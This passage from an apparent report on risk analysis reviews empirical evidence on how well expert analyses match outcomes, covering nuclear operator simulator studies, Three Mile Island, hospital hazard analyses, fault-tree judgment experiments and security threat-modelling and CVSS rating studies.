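Disagreement is more informative because it puts a minimum on the error. If two teams answer the same question and their estimates differ by a factor of R, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true value is. For the truck's arm, R was 14,000 after the coordinators had fixed the number of visits, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of about 120 or more, unless the two still had different events in mind.

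## Expert analyses compared with what later happened

Human error is one of the few parts of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) where researchers can check experts' breakdowns of the risk against an outcome, because they can stage an accident in a simulator and count how many crews fail. Elsewhere, the evidence comes mainly from one serious accident at a US plant and from hospitals' records of their own mistakes.

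### Reactor crews in a simulator

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. For the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes produced fourteen analyses that together covered fifteen tasks. Fourteen licensed crews worked through four simulated accidents at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Two began with a ruptured steam generator tube and two with a loss of feedwater, and each type had a simple and a complicated version. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored them had not seen the teams' predictions.

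Even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest predictions for each task, the remaining predictions for the same task differed by a factor of about 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about 10 in the feedwater scenarios. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator could not get a safe upper limit just by choosing the right method.

The predictions were furthest off for the hardest tasks. In the complicated tube rupture, crews had to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator after the radiation readings that normally point to it had failed. Seven of the fourteen crews failed to do so. One analysis team had put the probability of failure at 0.02. If that were right, the chance of seven or more failures would be about 4 in a billion.

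That team had assumed that crews would not need to diagnose anything once they had entered the emergency procedures. Its method adds the probability of a wrong diagnosis to the probability of a mistake in carrying out the response, so the assumption set the first probability to zero. Another team made the same assumption and gave a failure probability of 0.025 to a task that every crew failed. These look like structural errors, because better data on how often operators turn the wrong switch would not have fixed them. Some teams were too optimistic for a different reason. They correctly described what would make a task hard but did not raise its failure probability.

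In the feedwater scenarios, most teams were too pessimistic about crews that had already missed a deadline. Without feedwater, a crew can still cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means letting hot coolant out through valves while pumping cold water in. In the complicated version, two of the three steam generator level readings were wrong, and seven of the ten crews whose runs could be analysed started bleed and feed too late to meet the first deadline. All seven still met the second, starting in time to prevent core damage. Most teams had assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second. One team predicted a failure probability of 0.312, which would give only a 7% chance that all seven crews would succeed.

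The analysts here treated the failures as more closely linked than they were, while engineers usually worry about the opposite error of treating linked failures as independent. According to the NRC, the analysts focused on what stayed the same, such as the crew and the procedure, and paid too little attention to the new information that reached the crew as the accident developed.

The analysts' combined predictions ranked the four hardest tube-rupture tasks in the correct order. Teams that described specific ways a crew might go wrong often foresaw what crews did, but their probability estimates were not reliably closer to the results than other teams'.

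The study was a weak test of the failure probabilities predicted for the easy tasks. When none of fourteen crews fails, the 90% range for the true failure probability runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fit the result.

### Teams that agreed for different reasons

Almost every team in the Halden study used a different method, so nobody could tell how much of the variation came from the methods and how much from the people. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) therefore had nine teams use four methods in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, with two or three teams on each method. The teams visited the plant and interviewed its trainers, then predicted how crews would do in three scenarios on its simulator, though only four crews took part.

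Teams that used the same method mostly made predictions within a factor of ten of each other. The predictions as a whole also varied less than those at Halden, perhaps because of the plant visits, or because some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study and learned from it.

The agreement was weaker than it looked, because the teams had often reached similar totals through different reasoning. Forester and colleagues, who compared that reasoning, called the similarity "somewhat serendipitous". Two teams used a method that gives separate probabilities for misdiagnosing a problem and for failing to carry out the response. One team's probabilities of failing to carry out the response were about ten times the other's, partly because it had split the work into more steps. For one task, the other team considered a wrong diagnosis so unlikely that it hardly affected the total. After their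 interviews about the hardest task, one team concluded that the crews' experience would help them, while the other concluded that the crews' training was inadequate.

These differences matter to a plant that wants to reduce the risk. If crews fail because they misread the situation, the plant needs better instruments or training in diagnosis, but if they fail while carrying out the response, it may need simpler controls. A plant that compared only the methods' totals could find them similar and miss this choice. Methods that agree can also all be wrong. Three of the four appeared to underestimate the hardest task, although four crews are too few to show by how much.

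### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. Two years later the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that fault trees and event trees were a sound method. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They thought the factor of five was too small but declined to offer another number.

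One example Lewis and colleagues gave was the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, when a single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the probability is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disables all three, it is 1 in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), which is 1 in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason for the study's choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The two models differ only in whether the rods share a cause of failure, so averaging them hid a structural disagreement.

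Operating experience allowed a partial check of the study's estimate. During a test at a reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole rapid-shutdown system out of order. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Assuming monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system would be unavailable about 6 times in 100,000 when needed. That is four to five times the study's estimate.

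The power industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed with most of the review but thought the study had probably overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimates that the study understated the risk by a factor of less than four, if at all. The NRC sided with the reviewers. In January 1979 it sent Congress a policy statement that, as quoted by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, concluded that the study's estimate of overall accident risk was not reliable.

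Ten weeks later, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

The study had covered the kinds of events that combined in this accident. Six months before it happened, Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the study ranked transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater), small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that ranking.

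The study's analysts had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The reactor at Three Mile Island was of a different make from the two they examined, and such differences can matter a great deal. At one of the two, an automatic pump trip made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the calculation, and many other reactors had no such device. The reviewers had also been thinking mainly of operators who rescue a situation, as operators had after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They listed the study's failure to give credit for such rescues as a major reason why its estimates might be too high, but at Three Mile Island the operators' improvisation made things worse.

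The accident supports the study's list of dangers better than its estimate, but a single event can't show whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 3% chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC staff had counted. At the top of the study's error band, the chance was 15%.

### Hazards missing from hospital analyses

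Medication errors are common enough for researchers to check a list of predicted hazards against incident records. Hospitals often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps the steps of a process, lists what could go wrong at each one, and scores every failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would notice it. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the failures listed in two such analyses, of how English hospitals gave the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals.

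Of the 22 relevant incidents, 9 (41%) were types the teams had not listed. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records, and in the other two someone had prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug. All the incidents had happened before or around the time the teams began work, so the teams did not have to predict anything unprecedented. The staff on the teams knew the process well but still left out omitted doses, which their own colleagues had reported repeatedly.

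The teams' scores matched the incident reports no better. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. It is hard to know which estimate was more accurate, because staff don't report every mistake.

Two workshops at a clinic for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin provide a test of whether a second analysis would fill the gaps. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran them on the same day, with different methods and different but similarly qualified staff. One workshop found 61 risks and the other 72, and each found fewer than half of the risks the other found.

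Potts and colleagues used this overlap to estimate how many risks neither workshop had found, with a technique biologists use to estimate animal populations. The second workshop found about 37% of the first one's risks, counting partial matches as half. If it also found about 37% of all the other risks, its 72 risks are about 37% of the total. With a small statistical correction, that gives a total of about 190 risks, of which the two workshops together had found about 110.

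Even 190 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the workshops missed things independently. Both worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a key problem. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the steps on the diagram. More workshops with the same diagram would have produced more agreement without finding these hazards.

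### What near misses and simulations can test

No such record exists for the rarest accidents. You would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 20,000 reactor-years. Even that would test only the total rate, and couldn't distinguish between two fault trees that reach the same total through different pathways. There is no record of outcomes at all for AI catastrophes.

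Near misses, which engineers call *precursors*, provide some of the missing evidence because they show part of a pathway actually happening. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, notes that a plant's risk model can show how serious such an event was. In the earlier example, the plant has two cooling pumps and either is enough. If inspectors discover that one has been broken for some time, an analyst sets its failure probability to 1 and recalculates. The probability of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for as long as the fault lasted. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme applies this method to events at US plants.

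The calculation is based on the model's existing structure, so it can't reveal a missing pathway by itself, but an actual event can. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio after a loss of feedwater, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and the crew closed a backup valve before the core was damaged. A single event is little evidence of frequency, but it shows that the pathway exists and that trained operators can make that mistake.

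Simulations, by contrast, let researchers repeat the same rare situation until they have enough data to estimate the probability of a step, given everything that came before it. An AND gate needs this conditional probability, and the bleed-and-feed predictions got it wrong. But simulations can only test scenarios that someone has already thought of. In both simulator studies, the organisers chose the accidents and defined what counted as failure, so the teams didn't have to find the pathways themselves.

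## Experiments on how people read and fill in fault trees

Like the teams in the simulator studies, people who review a fault tree or fill in its numbers often start from someone else's idea of what could go wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether these people notice what a tree leaves out and whether the way it divides a harm changes the numbers they give.

### The car that wouldn't start

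*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) describes the best-known experiment, in which people saw a tree whose top event was a car failing to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results. College students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, then say how many of the delays each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree, while two smaller groups saw trees with three branches missing. The researchers later repeated the test with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

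Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The table shows how far people did so. Its last column gives the calculated share that "all other problems" would have received if people had ignored the omission and scaled up the remaining branches to total 100%.

| Who, and which branches were missing | People | "Other" on full tree | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | "Other" if people ignored the omission |
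|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if nothing were missing, even though the instructions had warned them that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Such a general warning therefore seems to have little effect.

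Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems too harsh. The mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of what they should have, while students who saw the same pruned tree gave it less than a third. But there were only 16 mechanics, and the figure for what they should have said comes from 13 others who saw the full tree.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged that cars were less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This matters more for a risk estimate than how people divide up 100 delays, because it means an incomplete tree can make the harm itself seem rarer, even to someone who is free to allow for causes missing from the diagram.

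These experiments compared people's answers with what other people said about the full tree, not with a count of real breakdowns. The results therefore show that people's answers depended on the diagram, but not which answers were closer to the truth. In a separate study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, for which there are official statistics. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. For the ten rarest, including botulism, measles and tornadoes, their estimates add up to about 1,800 deaths a year, while the true total was about 200. A tree with many small branches could lead people to make the same error, so we can't assume that more branches always help.

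The 1978 experiment also varied the tree in two other ways. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two made people judge it more important, although the two parts covered the same faults. The number of branches a cause had apparently affected people's judgments more than the amount of detail about it.

### Why people overlook missing branches

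The original explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come easily to mind. A diagram brings to mind the causes it shows. There are at least two other possible explanations. The branches may be ambiguous, so that people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Or people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case it would be reasonable to give little weight to "all other problems".

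Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, separately observed how people came up with causes, and examined how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when a tree's designer could not remove the ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. This is evidence against the charitable reading that people were sensibly deferring to an expert's diagram.

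If people neglect missing causes only because they don't think of them, asking them to think of more causes should help. Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested this remedy with managers in 1988. Four later experiments in Ofir (2000), *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, suggest that its success may depend on how much people know about the subject. The first confirmed that people who knew more were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. In the second, people who came up with more reasons for failure gave *less* to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In the last two, this feeling of ease or difficulty influenced people who knew less, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So a long brainstorm looks more promising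 for experienced engineers than for a lay panel, where it might backfire.

Availability doesn't easily explain why splitting a branch raises its share, because people could already see the whole branch. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. On a tree with seven branches, each would start at 14%. If one is split in two, there are eight branches, and the two halves together start at 25%. On a pruned tree with four branches, "all other problems" also starts at 25%, though the four original branches it now covers would together start at 57% on the full tree. Fox and Clemen argue that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for why people's answers depend on how a question is divided. Their account doesn't rule out availability,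 and both may well contribute.

If people tend to start from equal shares, reminding them of missing causes would not correct that. An analyst could check for this habit by asking the same people about the same harm, divided in two different ways, and seeing whether their answers are consistent.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, brought such findings under a general theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

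P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The important assumption is that naming the parts of an event can increase its support but not reduce it. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example that "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has at least as much support as "homicide", and usually more, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to those they knew about. Naming the parts of an event therefore raises its judged probability, and naming the parts of the alternative lowers it.

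Suppose four explanations each have support of 1, and exactly one of them is true. Someone judging the first explanation weighs it against "something else", which covers the other three. If the vagueness of "something else" halves their support, from 3 to 1.5, the first explanation gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. Each of the others also gets 40% when judged the same way, so the four probabilities add up to 160%.

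Koehler and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with 115 students and staff at Stanford. They described university students who had each taken a particular course and had one of four social science majors, and asked separately how likely each major was. The four answers should add up to 100%, but for 108 of the 115 people they added up to more. The excess was larger when the course fitted all four majors well, as statistics did, and smaller when it was an unlikely course for them, such as physics. Evidence that makes every explanation seem plausible can therefore raise all the estimates, even though the explanations can't all become more likely.

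The same arithmetic can be applied to the car experiment. On the full tree, students gave a total of 46.8% to "all other problems" and the three branches that the first pruned tree left out, and 53.2% to the rest, a ratio of 0.88. On the pruned tree, they gave 14.0% to "all other problems" and 86.0% to the rest, a ratio of 0.16. Students therefore gave the hidden causes about 19% of the weight they gave them when the branches were shown. The figure is also 19% for the second pruned tree, and 35% for the mechanics. The groups were small, so the match between the two student groups may be due to chance.

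According to Tversky and Koehler, these excess totals are larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. An analyst who asks "out of 100 such failures, how many?" may get more consistent answers, but the car experiment used that form of question and the effect was still large.

The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. So nobody can correct an expert's numbers by assuming that a finer breakdown always inflates them by a standard amount.

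If people's probability estimates depend on the descriptions they are given, structural and parameter disagreement are hard to separate. Two experts with the same knowledge may give different probabilities for the same cause because they filled in different trees. This may partly explain why, at the ammonia plant, the team that split the truck's unloading arm into four causes had by far the highest estimate.

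### Long chains of steps

Naming more alternatives, which meet at an OR gate, tends to raise an estimate, while naming more steps that must all happen can lower it because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a harm takes ten steps, each with a true probability of 0.95, so the chance of all ten is 60%. A cautious analyst who avoids near-certain estimates and gives each step 0.85 would get 20%. With only two steps, the same caution would lower the estimate from 90% to 72%.

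Caution of this sort can also make the result too high. If people start from equal shares, as Fox and Clemen suggest, they would start a yes-or-no question at 50% and adjust too little, so they would rate likely steps too low and unlikely steps too high. If three steps each had a true probability of 0.05 and an analyst gave each one 0.15, the result would be 27 times too high. The result for a long chain could therefore be wrong in either direction, and to tell which, the analyst needs to know whether most of the steps are likely or unlikely.

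Defenders of such chains usually argue that the multiplication is sound if the analyst judges each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. In the example of the three analysts, someone who shared Analyst 3's view of the criminals' AI model would reach 2.6% this way, but only 0.2% by multiplying the average for each step. If criminals have already broken in, their AI model is probably capable, so doubts about its capability should count much less in the later steps. An analyst who applies the same doubt in full at every step counts it several times.

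This defence is mathematically correct but hard to apply, because the analyst has to imagine that several surprising things have already happened and judge what else would then be different. In the Halden simulator study, most teams overestimated the difference, expecting crews who had missed one deadline to miss the next as well.

### From questionnaires to professional teams

Expertise reduces these effects but apparently doesn't remove them. Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, were still susceptible. Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which physicians and options traders also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

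*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, suggests that professional analysts may be less prone to availability bias because they weigh all the available information instead of making quick inferences. This is plausible, but a questionnaire about cars can't test it. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini describes the expert engineer's role as integrating disparate evidence from a project with past experience. The students had only a diagram and a row of blanks, with no project evidence to integrate.

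Experts can be badly overconfident even about a problem in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be for its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, all seven would miss once in 128 times. But the engineers may well have shared an error, since they all studied the same embankment.

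The car experiment probably applies least to teams that build their own trees and take their numbers from failure records. Such a team doesn't have to make its branches add up to 100%, so leaving out one branch doesn't automatically inflate the others. But its tree may have no "all other problems" branch, which amounts to giving unknown causes a probability of zero, lower than the 14% the students gave them.

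The experiment is much closer to the situation of a regulator or outside reviewer who must judge whether a finished tree is complete, or of an expert panel that fills in probabilities on a diagram someone else drew. An easy precaution for them is to list causes themselves before looking at the tree. They could then compare the two lists and use the overlap to estimate how many causes both lists have missed, as in the warfarin workshops, provided they hadn't started from the same map of the system as the people who drew the tree.

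## How consistently security analysts find and rate threats

Security analysts usually start from a description of a system rather than a ready-made tree, and think of the attacks themselves, which they call *threat modelling*. Some researchers have given many analysts the same system and compared the threats they found, and others have given them the same weakness and compared how serious they thought it was. Analysts who find different threats disagree about structure. When analysts rate the same threat differently, the rating studies suggest that many of them are answering different questions, rather than disagreeing only about a number.

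### Fourteen teams with the same checklist

Microsoft's STRIDE method is a checklist of six types of threat: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying an action, exposing private information, making a service unavailable, and gaining unauthorized privileges. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and note which types apply to each part. They then look up specific threats in a catalogue of 12 small threat trees.

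Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students in 14 teams apply STRIDE to a newspaper's digital publishing system. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and marked the reports of the first ten teams. On average, a team found 21 threats, missed 39 (64% of those that applied) and reported 5 that were wrong (about 19% of those it reported). The other four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and did slightly worse, missing 69% of the threats that applied and getting 24% of those they reported wrong.

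The median team did worse than these averages suggest, finding only about a quarter of the threats that applied to its version of the problem. The weakest team found 8 out of 60. Another found 53 out of 55, but it also reported 15 wrong ones, more than any other team. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that thought the search for threats was harder tended to do better at it.

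Scandariato and colleagues examined the omissions in the two categories that had the most, and found no threat that the teams regularly overlooked. A second team might therefore find threats that the first missed. If two median teams missed threats independently, together they would find about 45% of the threats. But the study did not report how much any two teams' lists overlapped, and the lists would be hard to compare because some teams analysed the whole system and others only the part that certain users see.

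### Three experts and one exam

No published experiment appears to have measured how far analysts agree on a whole attack tree, including its gates. Researchers could measure this with Mauw and Oostdijk's method, which compares trees by the sets of attacks they contain. Recent experiments have had other aims. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 38 students worked with attack trees that also show defences and with two other kinds of diagram, to test whether people with little technical background find such diagrams acceptable.

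The closest evidence is *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019). A bow-tie diagram has a top event in the middle, something like a fault tree of its causes on the left and something like an event tree of its consequences on the right. Three security experts each spent about an hour separately drawing one for cheating in a computer-based university exam. Together they found 12 distinct threats, only four of which appeared in more than one diagram. If no expert listed a threat twice, the counts imply that, on average, one expert's diagram contained about 44% of the threats in another's. The experts agreed even less on consequences, listing ten in total, of which eight were distinct.

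About 30 students also drew diagrams of the exam, in small groups and in half the time. In a second experiment, the same three experts and about 62 other students analysed an online shop. They used *misuse cases*, diagrams that show a system's normal uses alongside the ways someone could abuse it.

| | Exam: experts | Exam: students | Shop: experts | Shop: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 3 | 13 | 3 | 31 |
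| Average threats per diagram | 6 | 3.8 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Distinct threats in all diagrams | 12 | 14 | 18 | 48 |
| Distinct threats found by both groups | 7 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Hidden paper notes were the students' most common threat for the exam, appearing in 6 of their 13 diagrams, but at most one of the three experts included them. The experts concentrated on technical attacks, while the students, who had sat such exams, thought more about old-fashioned cheating. In the shop experiment, the students as a group found all but one of the experts' threats, plus 31 that the experts had not. The experts were much better at finding weaknesses and defences, averaging 8.7 defences per diagram compared with the students' 1.2.

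Three experts are too few for a reliable estimate of overlap, and half an hour or an hour is much less time than a real analysis would take. The counts also depend on how the researchers grouped similar answers. Some people wrote "information theft", while others named a specific way of stealing information. Meland and colleagues note that they could have merged more of these answers into broader categories. That would have made the analysts appear to agree more. The study did not estimate how many threats everyone had missed.

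Basic bow-tie diagrams and misuse cases do not show the order of steps in an attack or how threats depend on each other, so analysts who use them to list exactly the same threats could still disagree as Analysts 1 and 3 do.

### How the method directs the search

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in 2009, in experiments with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the students tended to find more threats with attack trees, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct or relevant. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. The practitioners also tended to find more threats with attack trees, while misuse cases drew attention to threats from earlier stages of a system's development. Karpati and colleagues therefore recommend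 using both.

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports on a larger project at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre funded by the Defense Department. The project compared three methods of finding threats, using more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals. Teams analysed a drone system and an application for aircraft maintenance. The thirteen teams that used STRIDE varied greatly in which threats they reported. The twenty-three that used Security Cards, a deck of brainstorming prompts, together covered the most types of threat, but their results also varied substantially. Seventeen teams used Persona non Grata, in which analysts invent specific attackers with motives, goals and skills. These teams were the most consistent and had the narrowest focus.

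Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods. With some methods, every team missed certain types of threat that professionals had identified. According to a Software Engineering Institute review from the same year, Persona non Grata produces few wrong threats, while Security Cards produce many. However, Mead points out that threats missing from the professionals' list may be wrong or only unusual. A team could therefore score lower for finding a threat the professionals had overlooked.

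The method with the most consistent results also covered the least. Its users agreed partly because they all looked for threats in the same area, so a manager who chose a method for its consistency would have ended up with the least coverage.

Methods can also change which threats people find without changing how many. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied 15 participants at two automotive companies. Some used STRIDE, which leaves prioritizing threats until the end, and others used a variant that starts with the most critical parts of the system. Both groups found threats at the same rate, but the group using the variant found twice as many high-priority threats, while the STRIDE group found more medium- and low-priority ones. With so few participants, the difference could be due to the people rather than the methods, but two analyses that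 list the same number of threats may still have little in common.

Professionals do not always follow the published methods. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 medical device security experts. These experts also looked for threats by considering how people use a device, a strategy that earlier research on threat modelling had not covered. Many experiments assign each team a method, so they may be a poor guide to how much experts agree when they can work in their own way.

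### Shared catalogues and shared omissions

If analysts forget different threats, giving them all the same catalogue seems an obvious remedy. The best-known catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, is a public list of techniques that real attackers have used. Scandariato and colleagues and Mead tested other aids, so their experiments are only indirect evidence of what ATT&CK would do.

Having a catalogue may not be enough to make analysts agree. All 14 STRIDE teams had the same threat trees and still missed about two-thirds of the threats that applied. Scandariato and colleagues thought the number of possibilities, up to 20 for a single category, overwhelmed the teams. The format of the catalogue may not matter much. Scandariato and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which seven professionals found similar numbers and types of threat with two different libraries of reusable threat models.

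Software that guides people through a catalogue may work better. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes a tool that automates much of the process. People who tried it agreed with a group of experts on what needed protecting, and four of them found every threat that the experts considered relevant. They still had to discard less relevant threats themselves. The result shows that people can choose well from a good list, which is much easier than noticing what is missing from it.

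Such studies often use the threat catalogue as the answer key, so they can't easily reveal gaps in the catalogue itself. In the STRIDE study, a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the threat trees, so the scattered omissions that Scandariato and colleagues observed were all from a known list. If a team had found a real threat outside the trees, it would have counted as a false alarm. Nobody would have noticed such a threat if all 14 teams had missed it.

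*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) provides some evidence that different methods share gaps. Practitioners tried three methods for finding threats to systems that use generative AI. They gave the highest ratings to one with tool support and a catalogue of threats specific to generative AI, particularly for helping them find such threats. But all three methods scored lowest on *socio-technical* threats, which arise from how people and organisations use a system. The researchers saw the same weakness when they mapped the threats that each method had helped to find. An organisation that compared results from all three could mistake this shared weakness for evidence that socio-technical threats were unimportant.

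ATT&CK probably carries a similar risk. It records techniques that somebody has already observed, so analysts who rely on it alone would all miss a new one. It could still be well worth using, since most attackers reuse methods that work. But when two analysts use the same catalogue, their agreement is weak evidence that their analysis is complete, as with the two warfarin workshops that shared a diagram.

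### Rating the same weakness

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of a software weakness. A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the weakness over a network and how badly an attack would compromise private data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical". Because all raters use the same questions and formula, two raters can score the same weakness differently only if they answer at least one question differently.

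In 2015, Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to rate the severity of weaknesses from the US National Vulnerability Database. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38% of those ratings fell into a different severity band from the official rating.

Wunder and colleagues tested a later version of the system on 196 people who used it at work and averaged 6.5 years' experience. Each rated four weaknesses of common types. The researchers focused on three questions that experienced raters had called troublesome, so their results probably overstate disagreement on the other five questions.

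For one question, raters judged whether an attack can affect parts of a system beyond the responsibility of whoever controls the vulnerable part. On each of five weaknesses, about 60% said no and 40% said yes. With that split, two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. For two of the five, the majority's answer was wrong according to the official guidance, so taking a vote would not have helped.

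Raters also had to say whether the victim has to do something for the attack to succeed. For malicious code that sits on a web page and runs for every visitor, 58% said yes and most of the others said no. They understood the attack in the same way but disagreed about whether visiting the page counts as doing something. They similarly disagreed about whether an attack is "local" or comes over the network if the victim downloads a harmful file and then opens it. Like the teams at the ammonia plant, the raters disagreed more about what the words meant than about what would happen.

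Official guidance covers many of these cases, but 30% of the raters had never read it. Those who used it when rating did better, while years of experience with the system made no difference.

### The same raters nine months later

Many raters also changed their own ratings over time, which suggests that they did not each have a settled interpretation. Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the raters to rate two of the same weaknesses again, mixed with two new ones. Of these raters, 68% put at least one of the repeated weaknesses in a different severity band.

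| Weakness | Raters | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals which software it runs | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in a document reader | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protective setting on a website | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Altogether, 43% of the repeated ratings changed band. They moved up about as often as down, which looks more like noise than like people learning or becoming more cautious. The changes were also spread across raters rather than concentrated among a few careless ones. About 68% of people changed at least one rating, as we would expect if everyone had the same chance of changing each rating.

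These weaknesses were harder to rate than most. The researchers had chosen two because people disagreed about them in the first survey. The other two only make an attack easier and don't allow one by themselves, so some raters thought they shouldn't get a score at all. A small change in score can also move a rating into a different band. At work, about ten people usually take part in an assessment, which may reduce some of the noise. Still, part of the disagreement between two analysts arises because either of them might give a different rating on another day. An expert elicitation could measure this with little extra effort by asking the same experts a few of the questions again later.

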